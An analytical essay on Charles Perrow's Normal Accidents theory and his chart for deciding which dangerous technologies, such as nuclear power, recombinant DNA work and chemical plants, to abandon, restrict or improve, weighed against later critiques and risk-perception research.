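# Charles Perrow's test for which dangerous technologies to abandon, restrict or improve

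## How Perrow sorted technologies into three groups

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organisations who taught at Yale. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He used this argument to sort dangerous technologies into three groups, based on how large a catastrophe each could cause and how much it would cost to do without it. He thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It should restrict some marine transport and recombinant DNA work, which splices genes from one species into another. It should tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and air traffic.

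Until 1979 Perrow had written mostly about bureaucracy and corporate power. That year he was asked to write a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled soon deciding that the cause was how the parts of such a plant connect, rather than corporate power. He thought that a system built that way should perhaps not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe.

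The accident began on 28 March 1979, when a small leak, perhaps a cupful of water, set off a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had left shut two days earlier blocked the water, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened, which then stuck open. The control panel showed only that a signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut while a third of the reactor's cooling water drained away. Dick Piccard's *Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course summary of the book, puts all four failures within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and more than half the core melted.

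Each of these failures would have been easy to handle alone, and some had happened before. The same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut the water supply in the same way in 1977, and an engineer at another utility had described the whole sequence in a report that reached the regulator sixteen months before the accident. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow reviewed these warnings but still denied that anyone could have prevented the accident. He argued that utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that people could pick out the few that mattered only in hindsight. This dismisses the engineer's report a little too quickly, given how exact it was. His better argument is that operators would have had to know which kind of accident they were in before they could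 apply the right instruction. The new instructions that the reactor's builder issued afterwards proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the revised version restored most of the old one.

### The theory of accidents

Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or incomprehensible ways. On an assembly line, a stoppage in the middle holds up the next station and everyone can see why; Perrow called such interactions linear. If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a single fault will produce two sets of symptoms. The difference between systems is one of degree. Even very complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions, and Piccard suggests that the dangerous ones are perhaps 90 per cent linear and others 99 per cent.

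A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators cannot delay its processes or change the order of its steps, and only one method reaches the goal. Designers have to provide backups in advance, because there will be no time to improvise them. Complexity and tight coupling do not always occur together. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the dam as an example of a system that is tightly coupled but linear. When a dam fails, the cause is plain and nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

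Where both properties are present, Perrow expected system accidents, in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to harm along an expected path. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* gives an example of an unexpected path, in which a tanker grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi and the crew felt only a slight jar. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed and thinned, then leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

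Accidents like this are uncommon. According to Piccard's summary, American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow considered a tenth of these to be accidents and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those to be system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public. Perrow used "normal" in his title to mean that the accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. He explained on page 5, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

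Perrow thought better management would reduce such accidents but could not end them. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because a fast and invariable process leaves operators no room to follow their own ideas. But if a system is also complex, its operators need freedom to act, because only the people closest to an unforeseen combination of failures have much chance of working out what is going on. He could find no way for one organisation to provide both. He also doubted that added safety devices would solve the problem, since they bring new parts that can fail and interact.

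### From accidents to a chart

A system accident in a bakery is only a nuisance, so Perrow had to consider who would be hurt before he could turn his theory into a recommendation. He divided victims into four classes. First-party victims are the operators. Second-party victims are other staff and users, such as passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom radiation and toxic chemicals can reach. He explained on page 67 that the classes matter because, from operators to future generations, the number of people at risk rises steeply, they receive less in return for bearing the risk, and the risks are less well known.

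Perrow counted only accidents and excluded victims of what he called run-of-the-mill pollution (p. 70). The smoke from a coal-fired power station therefore adds nothing to its catastrophic potential, meaning its capacity to kill or injure very many people in one accident. In 1985, the reviewer for the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law found this "strangely myopic" in an author so concerned with people not yet born.

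Perrow counted an accident as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100 second-party victims, though he said a threshold of 200 would not change the analysis (p. 343 of the book). He ignored operators' deaths entirely. For bystanders and future generations, he gave rough estimates instead of a threshold. He ranked nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and DNA accidents highest, with possible tolls that were "very, very large indeed". Chemical plants and ships with toxic or explosive cargoes ranked somewhat lower, since their accidents would normally have hundreds of victims rather than thousands or millions.

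Perrow's estimate for chemical plants proved too low within the year. On 3 December 1984, poison gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, and Perrow later put the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. The worst chemical explosion in his book, in Germany in 1921, had killed 550. He took Bhopal as evidence of how hard it is to have a catastrophe. Hundreds of plants had carried the same potential for decades, but a disaster on that scale also needs the right wind, a dense population close by, flimsy houses and no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have matched Bhopal under those conditions. This is a good reason to think such disasters are rare, but a rating of potential should reflect how large they can be, so Bhopal ought to have moved chemical plants closer to the top of his list.

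Perrow then placed the technologies on a chart. The horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, his rating of a system's combined potential for system accidents and component failure accidents. Simple systems can therefore rate high too. In 1972, a small industrial dam in West Virginia failed for straightforward reasons and destroyed the community of Buffalo Creek. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, or what society would lose or spend by meeting the same need in another way or doing without.

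Curves divide the chart into three regions. The systems to abandon are in one corner, where catastrophic potential is high and alternatives are cheap. High catastrophic potential alone is not enough to put a technology there. The region that wraps around this corner holds the systems to restrict, and the rest of the chart holds those to tolerate and improve. Perrow supplied no formula for the curves, and on page 342 he called the whole exercise "impressionistic".

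### What went where, and why

Perrow would abandon two systems, nuclear power and nuclear weapons (p. 304). He thought that no technological imperative required either of them, and that solar power or safe coal-fired plants could supply the electricity. He admitted that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic dislocation, but thought this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area (p. 347). The Columbia reviewer called his treatment of the economics vague and superficial. The criticism has some merit, because half of the test depends on the cost of alternatives, and for nuclear power Perrow offered little more than this comparison between economic dislocation and an accident.

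Perrow would restrict shipping and DNA research, for different reasons. Society can hardly do without shipping, but considerable effort could make some of it less risky. DNA research promised benefits large enough to justify some risk. Perrow answered the objection that strict safety rules would hand the genetic engineering market to Japan by saying that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms sold the products. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highways, because they correct themselves to some extent and modest efforts would make them better still.

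Some accounts reduce the three groups to two. The Columbia reviewer, for example, wrote of redesigning some systems and eradicating others, which loses the distinction between restricting a technology and improving it. The table shows the groups alongside Perrow's other chart, which plots systems by interaction and coupling.

| System | Interactions and coupling | Possible victims outside the system | Group |
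|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Complex, tight | Very large numbers | Abandon |
| Nuclear weapons | Complex, tight | Very large numbers | Abandon |
| Recombinant DNA work | Complex, tight | Very large numbers | Restrict |
| Marine transport (some) | Linear, tight | Normally hundreds | Restrict |
| Chemical plants | Complex, tight | Normally hundreds | Tolerate and improve |

Perrow would abandon nuclear plants and keep chemical plants, though both sit in the same cell of his interaction chart and he expected system accidents in both. Both transform materials out of sight inside vessels and pipes, and their operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. The accident theory can't explain why he treated them differently. The two differ in the size of the worst accident, the harm to later generations, and the ease of replacement. A country can make electricity in several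 ways, but it is hard to see what would replace the chemical industry as a whole. Piccard's summary adds a difference in experience. The chemical industry was large, mature and mostly well run, while nuclear power at the time of Three Mile Island had about 500 reactor-years of experience, fewer than 35 of them with reactors of that size.

DNA work is the clearest example of the second axis affecting the result. Perrow ranked its worst accidents with those of nuclear power, and only its expected benefits kept it out of the group to abandon. The chart does not fully explain his placement of marine transport. He put its likely victims in the same range as those of chemical plants, and its interactions are more linear, but he treated it more severely. The reason he gave was the effort needed to improve it. He had found that new equipment at sea tended to increase the pressure to sail faster and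 carry more, with no gain in safety. How easily an industry can be reformed is a reasonable consideration, but neither axis measures it, so the chart omits part of the basis for his sorting.

### Later versions

Perrow ended the book by describing catastrophes as warning signals and interpreting them. One signal, as quoted by the internet research centre CAIDA, is "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities". The others are to redesign the system whatever the short-run cost, and to regulate it however imperfect the regulation. These signals match the three groups only loosely, but they show that Perrow did not want tolerated systems to be left alone.

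In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow turned from choosing among technologies to limiting what any disaster could destroy, whether its cause was nature, industry or terrorism. According to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, he wanted to break up concentrations of energy (including explosive and toxic substances), of people near them, and of economic and political power. He argued that prevention would always fall short, so the targets had to be smaller. Lewis Branscomb, reviewing the book in *Risky business* (2007), pointed out that if firms and governments perform as badly as Perrow believed, they are unlikely to carry out this advice either.

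His view of nuclear power wavered in the same years. At 81 he told IEEE Spectrum, for the profile *A Career That's No Accident*, that reactors could be made safer than he had thought and that he had grown more afraid of the alternative, global warming. These changes would move nuclear power along both axes of his chart, away from the corner.

Perrow returned to the subject after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked a Japanese nuclear plant. Within weeks, in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), he wrote that nothing people build except nuclear bombs has as much catastrophic potential as a nuclear plant. His estimate was lower than in 1984, however. He wrote that a serious accident could kill hundreds or even thousands of people and contaminate large areas for up to a century. The deaths alone would no longer set a reactor apart from Bhopal, so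 the case against nuclear plants depends more on the contaminated land. That November, in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he argued that some industrial systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist" because no human effort can make them safe.

A year later he repeated that society should abandon existing nuclear plants, which it could not break up into smaller independent units. He also wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima had been a normal accident. Managers had ignored warnings and evaded rules, and complexity and coupling had made the accidents worse but had not caused them. He had said much the same of Bhopal. By his account, then, the worst industrial disasters since 1984 were preventable, and the case for abandoning nuclear power came to rest as much on the ordinary failings of the people in charge as on the theory of system accidents.

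## Whether dangerous systems can be made safe instead of abandoned

Perrow's case for abandoning a technology depends on the claim that nobody can prevent its accidents. If better managers, engineers or regulators could prevent them, a country could keep its nuclear plants and improve them, as Perrow recommended for chemical plants. Critics have made this argument about each of the three groups, but some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

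### Why Perrow expected some accidents to escape any management

Perrow started from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. In *Accidents, Normal* he listed what can be faulty in any system: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Builders know this, so they add backups and alarms. But every backup adds parts and connections, which makes the system more complex.

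In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the builders had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Perrow also relied on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had studied cases where one cause disables several components at once. Engineers kept adding components to guard against such failures, and Hagen concluded that the added complexity was causing them (p. 73 of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*).

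Backups can also lead people to take more risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its booster rockets, and managers approved its launch in cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues give this example in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 article that develops the same critique.

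If a system's backups cannot catch every failure, its operators have to catch the rest. Perrow argued that such a system faces a dilemma because it needs both central control and operators who are free to improvise. He found that risky systems mostly erred towards central control because designers and managers prefer it. He concluded that no management could prevent every accident.

This argument shows that some accidents are inevitable, but not how often they will happen. An accident is inevitable in Perrow's sense whether it happens every thirty years or every million years. The argument also applies only while a system stays complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow knew of systems that had changed. Separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced. Although he wanted to close nuclear plants,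 he allowed that people might in time find ways to make them highly reliable.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley noticed that some organisations ran hazardous systems with far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory led them to expect. The group included the political scientist and former attack pilot Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin, and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), they picked organisations they already thought exceptional: the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of a Californian utility, and two navy aircraft carriers in peacetime. They later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work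 on deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft.

Researchers studying aircraft carriers seemed to find the combination of centralised and decentralised control that Perrow had thought impossible. The navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land, and a senior officer supervised them. The researchers also reported that leaders treated safety and performance as equally important, and that crews learned from small incidents. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist associated with the group, thought a shared culture made this combination possible, because people with the same training and priorities can act alone without working against each other. The group inferred that high-reliability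 organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents, are possible even where Perrow expected failure.

Its members were more careful than some of their followers. Rochlin worried that the term "high-reliability" implied an absolute standard and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The group offered no recommendations and never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation.

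Dulac and colleagues object that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves written that people in these organisations worked with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side, whereas Perrow defined complexity by interactions that people cannot fully foresee.

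Perrow's chart supports about half of this objection. He classified airways and power grids as tightly coupled but linear, so he expected few system accidents in them, and their good records could not refute him.

Diablo Canyon is a better case for the Berkeley group, since a nuclear plant is Perrow's leading example of a complex, tightly coupled system. Bourrier later did fieldwork there and at several other nuclear plants. Workers departed from the formal rules often at some plants and rarely at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organised. So management matters within a single technology. But a few good years at one plant are weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in several decades.

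The sailor's power to abort a landing is also a weaker answer to Perrow than it first appears. Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor can only abort, which is almost always safe, and needs to know nothing about the rest of the system to do so. By contrast, a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and such near misses have happened. The operators at Three Mile Island had no equivalent of waving off an aircraft, and following their training made the accident worse.

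Another doubt is whether safety comes first in these organisations. An aircraft carrier has little to lose by waiting during exercises, but much more in war. Even air traffic controllers may have other priorities. Perrow admitted in 1999 that his questions had led controllers to talk to him about safety. The writer William Langewiesche, who did not assume that safety was their priority, found that they judged themselves by how efficiently they filled the landing slots (p. 383).

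### Designing the hazard out

The engineers Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but say redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and they count it among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts so that failures cannot spread, remove needless complexity, or fit interlocks that block an unsafe action. Plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors without adding anything for an operator to watch. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, because measures such as lifeboats help passengers regardless of why the ship sinks.

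This is the strongest reply to the inevitability argument, because several of these measures make a system simpler. It is a little unfair to Perrow, though, because his encyclopedia entry offered complete redesign, with more linear interactions and looser coupling, as an alternative to abandonment. As examples, he wrote that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones, which the industry had scaled up from a smaller naval design, and that there was no engineering reason to put spent fuel pools on top of reactors.

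Perrow and the engineers therefore agree on much of the remedy but disagree about whether anyone will adopt it. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but that designers choose complex, tightly coupled ones because they are more efficient and can do more. Perrow thought that competition was pushing firms toward bigger plants that run hotter and faster.

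The engineers' critique is more damaging to the way Perrow sorted technologies. He rated whole industries, but Leveson and colleagues argue that plants in the same industry can differ greatly in complexity and coupling. In their view, American nuclear plants resembled one another because of political decisions, not because nuclear reactions required it. If so, a country should judge each design separately and could abandon one kind of reactor while keeping another. This approach is less applicable to nuclear weapons because their purpose is to explode. Designers cannot substitute a material without that explosive power, so they can only make an accidental detonation less likely.

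Leveson and colleagues also cite a footnote on page 97 in which Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make his theory partly circular. They argue that his ratings fail because commercial aircraft, which he rated complex and tightly coupled, have few accidents, while refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing and so as low on his chart, have many. This is a weak test because Perrow put chemical plants in the same cell as aircraft and made no claim about the total number of accidents, most of which are component failures in every kind of system.

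A fairer test would measure complexity and coupling plant by plant. Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, and Eli Berniker did this for oil refineries, and Perrow reported that their results supported his theory. The largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years, and owners had modified and added to them for longer than anyone working there could remember. Age may therefore explain part of the result, but the complexity of these old refineries is still hard to reconcile with the expectation that systems become simpler with experience.

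The engineers also think that Perrow and the Berkeley group both wrongly assume that accidents begin with something failing. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal burst of noise in the sensors as they unfolded, the software treated this as a sign of touchdown, and the engines shut off too early. More reliable parts or more backups would not have helped. The example widens Perrow's problem, because designers must now look for dangerous combinations of working parts as well as broken ones. But someone checking the whole design could have found the conflict before launch, which suggests where to look for a remedy.

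### Regulators who learned from mistakes

Morone and Woodhouse (1988) began *Averting Catastrophe* by asking why civilian technology had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many warnings and close calls. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, they described "a surprisingly intelligent process", though they had expected to find that regulators had bungled. Regulators protected against the worst outcomes, leaned towards caution, tested before harm occurred, ranked the risks and learned from errors. Regulators did not do all of this in every case, or always do it well.

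Pesticides are their main example of learning from error. Soon after the first inorganic sprays appeared in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Researchers enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and confirmed that the spray was killing the bees. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and fruit growers quickly complied. The process was much slower with DDT, because persuasive evidence of harm took about 25 years to accumulate.

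In the 1970s biologists themselves warned that bacteria altered by gene splicing could escape from laboratories, and safety rules were in force before anyone had been harmed. By 1988 scientists had carried out thousands of experiments without a known health problem. These rules were close to what Perrow meant by restricting a technology, so the case supports his middle group. It also suggests that a society can relax a restriction as it learns more.

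Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might have been lucky and that cancers from chemicals already in use might still appear. Their evidence left out military technology, where they thought the potential for catastrophe was almost certainly greater, and other countries, which excludes both Bhopal and Chernobyl. Beekeepers could lose some hives and then change the rules, but Morone and Woodhouse recognised that trial and error is a poor method when an error is irreversible or could harm millions of people, as losing a city to a reactor accident would.

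Perrow's later evidence suggests that luck is a large part of the explanation. Only local conditions kept the 17 American releases he cited from matching Bhopal. In 1985 another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had an accident similar to Bhopal's, but it released less gas, the gas was less toxic, and hospitals treated about 100 people. According to Perrow, federal safety inspectors had found the plant very safe shortly before the accident. Afterward they decided the accident had been bound to happen and fined the company. Regulators may well have learned from it, but if so, it was because the release was small.

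### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory most directly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He collected accidents and near misses from the organisations that run American nuclear weapons and asked which theory better explained each one. He found high-reliability theory inadequate, even though the record had seemed to favour it at the start because no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

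By Perrow's account, Sagan found that training was ineffective, that the organisations often did not learn from accidents, and that the lessons they drew could make matters worse. Units protected their own interests, and production pressures and a macho culture came before safety. Perrow saw these findings as adding to his theory. He had blamed the structure of systems, and Sagan showed how rivalry and confusion inside organisations make failures more likely and harder to correct.

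Near misses can support either theory. Perrow had described one in *Normal Accidents* (p. 287). In 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused American command posts to receive warnings of incoming missiles. The routine test message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip changed the zero to a two. Bomber crews started their engines, but within three minutes officers had established that neither satellites nor radar showed a launch. A pessimist can emphasize that such a small fault started the alarm, while an optimist can emphasize that independent checks quickly ended it. Leveson and colleagues say that readers can interpret Sagan's whole collection of near misses in both ways.

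*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related problem that a system could still have a normal accident tomorrow, however long it has run without one. Analysts can also sometimes redraw a system's boundary to change whether an event counts as a normal accident.

Sagan's findings about learning are better evidence against high-reliability theory than the near misses are, because they are harder to interpret in the theory's favour. According to the theory, the organisations he studied should have examined and corrected their mistakes, but often they did not. These organisations had strong reasons to be careful, and they ran the kind of system that Perrow most wanted to abandon.

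### If the worst disasters were failures of management

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, leaves its main concepts vague and has little relevance to policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that even Perrow's central example doesn't fit the theory, because management failures, especially in passing on information, are enough to explain the accident. The engineer's report that the regulator had before the accident supports this explanation. Hopkins also suggested that Perrow wanted to protect operators from blame, and pointed out that blaming management does this just as well.

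In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow judged that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and he classed none of the four as a true system accident. He rejected the view, held by many readers, that these events had proved him right. The magazine Technology Review still took that view in its 2000 notice of the book, writing that the four disasters had borne out his warnings "perfectly".

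This changes the argument for abandoning any technology. By Perrow's definition, people can prevent component failures, so he needed a separate reason to think that they would not. His ratings of how dangerous each technology is stay the same, because net catastrophic potential covers both kinds of accident. A reactor that melts down through negligence contaminates as much land as one that melts down through an unforeseeable chain of events.

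Perrow gave several reasons why it is hard to make dangerous systems safe. Firms under pressure to produce cut corners, and petrochemical companies give their riskiest work to contractors, whose deaths are not counted in the industry's figures. Investigations protect the powerful, as Perrow's student Leo Tasca found when he compared official reports on four shipping collisions with the court cases that followed. In each case, the investigators had ignored the facts that made the shipowner liable. Insurers once pressed their clients to be safe, but one large reinsurer cut back on inspectors after finding that it earned more by trading currencies with the premiums.

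These are good reasons to expect preventable accidents, but they apply to chemical plants as much as to nuclear ones, so they explain no better than the accident theory why Perrow would keep chemical plants and abandon nuclear ones. They also describe conditions that a government can change. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) reports that Hopkins, in work on an accident at Longford in Australia, favours the "safety case", in which a company must show a regulator how it will control its hazards. Australia, Britain and the European Union have been adopting this approach for several high-risk industries.

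A regulator that enforced such a rule well could move a technology from the group to abandon into the group to restrict. It would have to keep enforcing the rule for as long as the technology was in use, even when money was short and nothing had gone wrong for years. NASA also had formal safety reviews, but Dulac and colleagues report that at any given time the space shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

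## Whether the risk of catastrophe should outweigh ordinary harm and cost

Suppose one system kills 100 people every year. Another usually kills nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. Both have 100 expected deaths a year, a figure found by multiplying the number of people each possible accident would kill by its probability and adding the results. Over fifty years, the first system will kill 5,000 people, while the second has a 99.5 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 0.5 per cent chance of killing a million or more.

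Anyone who cares only about expected deaths has no reason to prefer one system to the other, but Perrow's test treats them very differently. The second system, which could kill a million people, has enormous catastrophic potential, so he would abandon it if a substitute were cheap. The first, which kills 100 people every year, would rank very low on his chart if its victims were operators or died from everyday pollution, because he counted neither. He therefore needed a reason to give a million deaths that will probably never happen more weight than 100 that happen every year.

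### Perrow's reasons

One of Perrow's reasons was that the victims of a catastrophe have often neither agreed to the risk nor gained from it. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he complained that risk assessors fail to distinguish risks that firms impose for profit and could reduce from risks that people accept for pleasure, such as skiing (p. 309). He also separated active risks, which people can partly control, from passive ones. Flying on holiday is a passive risk even though the passenger chooses it, because the passenger has no control over the aircraft. Perrow thought that markets give people some protection against active risks, but that governments must step in for passive ones (p. 313).

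Consent is a good reason to treat a bystander's death differently from a skier's, but it has nothing to do with how many people die at once. People who live downwind of a coal-fired power station never agreed to breathe its smoke either, and those it kills die one at a time. The argument from consent would therefore count against imposed risks of every size, and Perrow's chart leaves out most of the small ones.

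His point about communities fits the test better. Piccard's summary compares 50 people who die in traffic accidents across a state during a holiday weekend with 50 who die in a single town of 100, where the survivors also lose their community. After the Buffalo Creek dam failed, the sociologist Kai Erikson described how survivors struggled to build new lives without the neighbours and relatives who had held their community together. These losses depend on people dying together, but an analyst could still include them by adding the ruined community and the contaminated land to the deaths, then multiplying the total by the probability of the accident. The second invented system would then come out worse than the first without any special rule about catastrophes.

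Another difficulty is that analysts have to calculate the figure of 1 in 10,000 for an accident that has never happened. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes the nuclear critic John Holdren, who argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes its tiny probabilities meaningless. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the analysis of the second invented system is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000 a year, and expected deaths rise from 100 to almost 600.

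Experts do make errors of this kind. A committee that reviewed the US government's main study of reactor accidents was certain that the study understated its uncertainty, but could not tell by how much. Researchers also asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could go before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

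Uncertainty is a stronger objection to the second system, because people can count the deaths the first one causes. If the second system's true risk is lower than the estimate, expected deaths can fall by at most 100 a year, but if it is higher, they can rise by thousands. This asymmetry is a reason to use a higher probability of catastrophe, but someone who does so is still comparing expected deaths.

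Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks what case against catastrophes remains when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In one example, 1,000 people each face a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of death. In another, they share a single 1 in 1,000 chance of all dying together. Both have one expected death. Someone might prefer the separate risks because they dislike deaths in large numbers, or because they dislike a shared fate that no individual can influence. The first motive seems to value a life more if other lives end with it, and some researchers argue that officials have a moral duty simply to save as many people as they can. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks the second motive may be easier to defend ethically, although people more often call it irrational. Perrow's arguments about consent and control fit the second motive, but his chart reflects the first, since he rated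 systems largely by how many people they could kill.

### Three kinds of rationality

Perrow thought that people who compare only expected deaths use just one of three kinds of rationality. He called this kind absolute rationality and associated it with economists and engineers, who would choose between coal and nuclear power by comparing the deaths per megawatt so far.

Psychologists who study limited rationality examine the shortcuts people take with hard problems. Perrow thought some of the supposed mistakes were sensible. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people estimated a probability about a man called Jack using the make-up of his group, but ignored that information once they had read a useless description of him. Perrow replied that they had reasonably assumed the experimenters gave them the description for a purpose (p. 319). He similarly defended public alarm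 after Three Mile Island. Experts had called such an accident extremely unlikely, so people could fairly wonder whether this was the one accident in 300 years or the first of many (p. 320).

Perrow believed that most people live by social and cultural rationality, which considers ties between victims, later generations and what a community values. He defined an expert as someone who solves problems better than other people but runs a higher risk of posing the wrong one (p. 322). An economist who is good with numbers, for example, will turn a question about energy into one about numbers. Perrow admitted that he had the same weakness as a sociologist, and thought society needed both. However, he went too far when he argued that society should avoid a technology that arouses even mistaken fears, because the fears are real. That argument would count against vaccines wherever enough people fear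 them.

### How experts and the public rated thirty activities

Perrow found support for this third kind of rationality in the work of Decision Research, a company in Oregon. *Rating the Risks* describes a survey in which students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of an Active Club and a group of experts ranked thirty activities and technologies from least to most risky. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times the risk.

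The students and the League members put nuclear power first. The Active Club put it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than any other group did. The experts were more worried about X-rays, surgery and swimming. For 25 of the activities, the researchers could compare the scores with estimates of yearly deaths. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The other groups' scores were only moderately related to the estimates.

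The researchers then asked all four groups to rate the activities on nine characteristics, including whether people faced the risk voluntarily, how well they knew it, whether they dreaded it and whether it could cause a catastrophe. The groups largely agreed, and they rated nuclear power at or near the worst extreme on all nine. But the experts' overall risk scores had no relation to any of these characteristics. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' scores almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, together with the deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years.

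Perrow concluded that the public had a richer idea of risk than the experts did (p. 328). That is a fair reading of the dread ratings, but the groups also disagreed about facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's reactor study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. Two people with identical values would rate nuclear power very differently if one believed the respondents' estimates and the other believed the study's. Disasters played only a small part in most of the thirty activities, so the survey is mainly evidence about nuclear power.

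The public's estimates may well have been too high. In other studies, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated rare and dramatic causes of death. They thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, which in fact killed about 11 times as many. Experts also made mistakes. When the researchers showed professional mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with half of the main branches missing, the mechanics did little better than other people at allowing for the missing causes. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that the public still rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, and medical X-rays as less risky.

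### A choice between options

In a May 1984 review, *Beyond Body Counts*, Steven Kelman, a professor of public policy at Harvard, found the book's treatment of risk assessment oversimplified but sometimes insightful. He noticed that Perrow disagreed with defenders of nuclear power more about how likely a meltdown was than about how bad it would be. He also asked whether more experience with reactors and genetic engineering would make surprises rarer, but said he did not know. If Kelman was right, much of the dispute is about evidence, and there is much more evidence now than in 1984.

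The two faults that the Columbia reviewer found in 1985, the neglect of everyday pollution and the inadequate treatment of economic cost, make each other worse. Closing a reactor removes its catastrophic potential, but if a coal plant replaces it, more people will die from smoke. Perrow's horizontal axis does not include those deaths. They could be counted in the cost of alternatives on the vertical axis, but he never worked out how many people his coal-fired substitute would kill.

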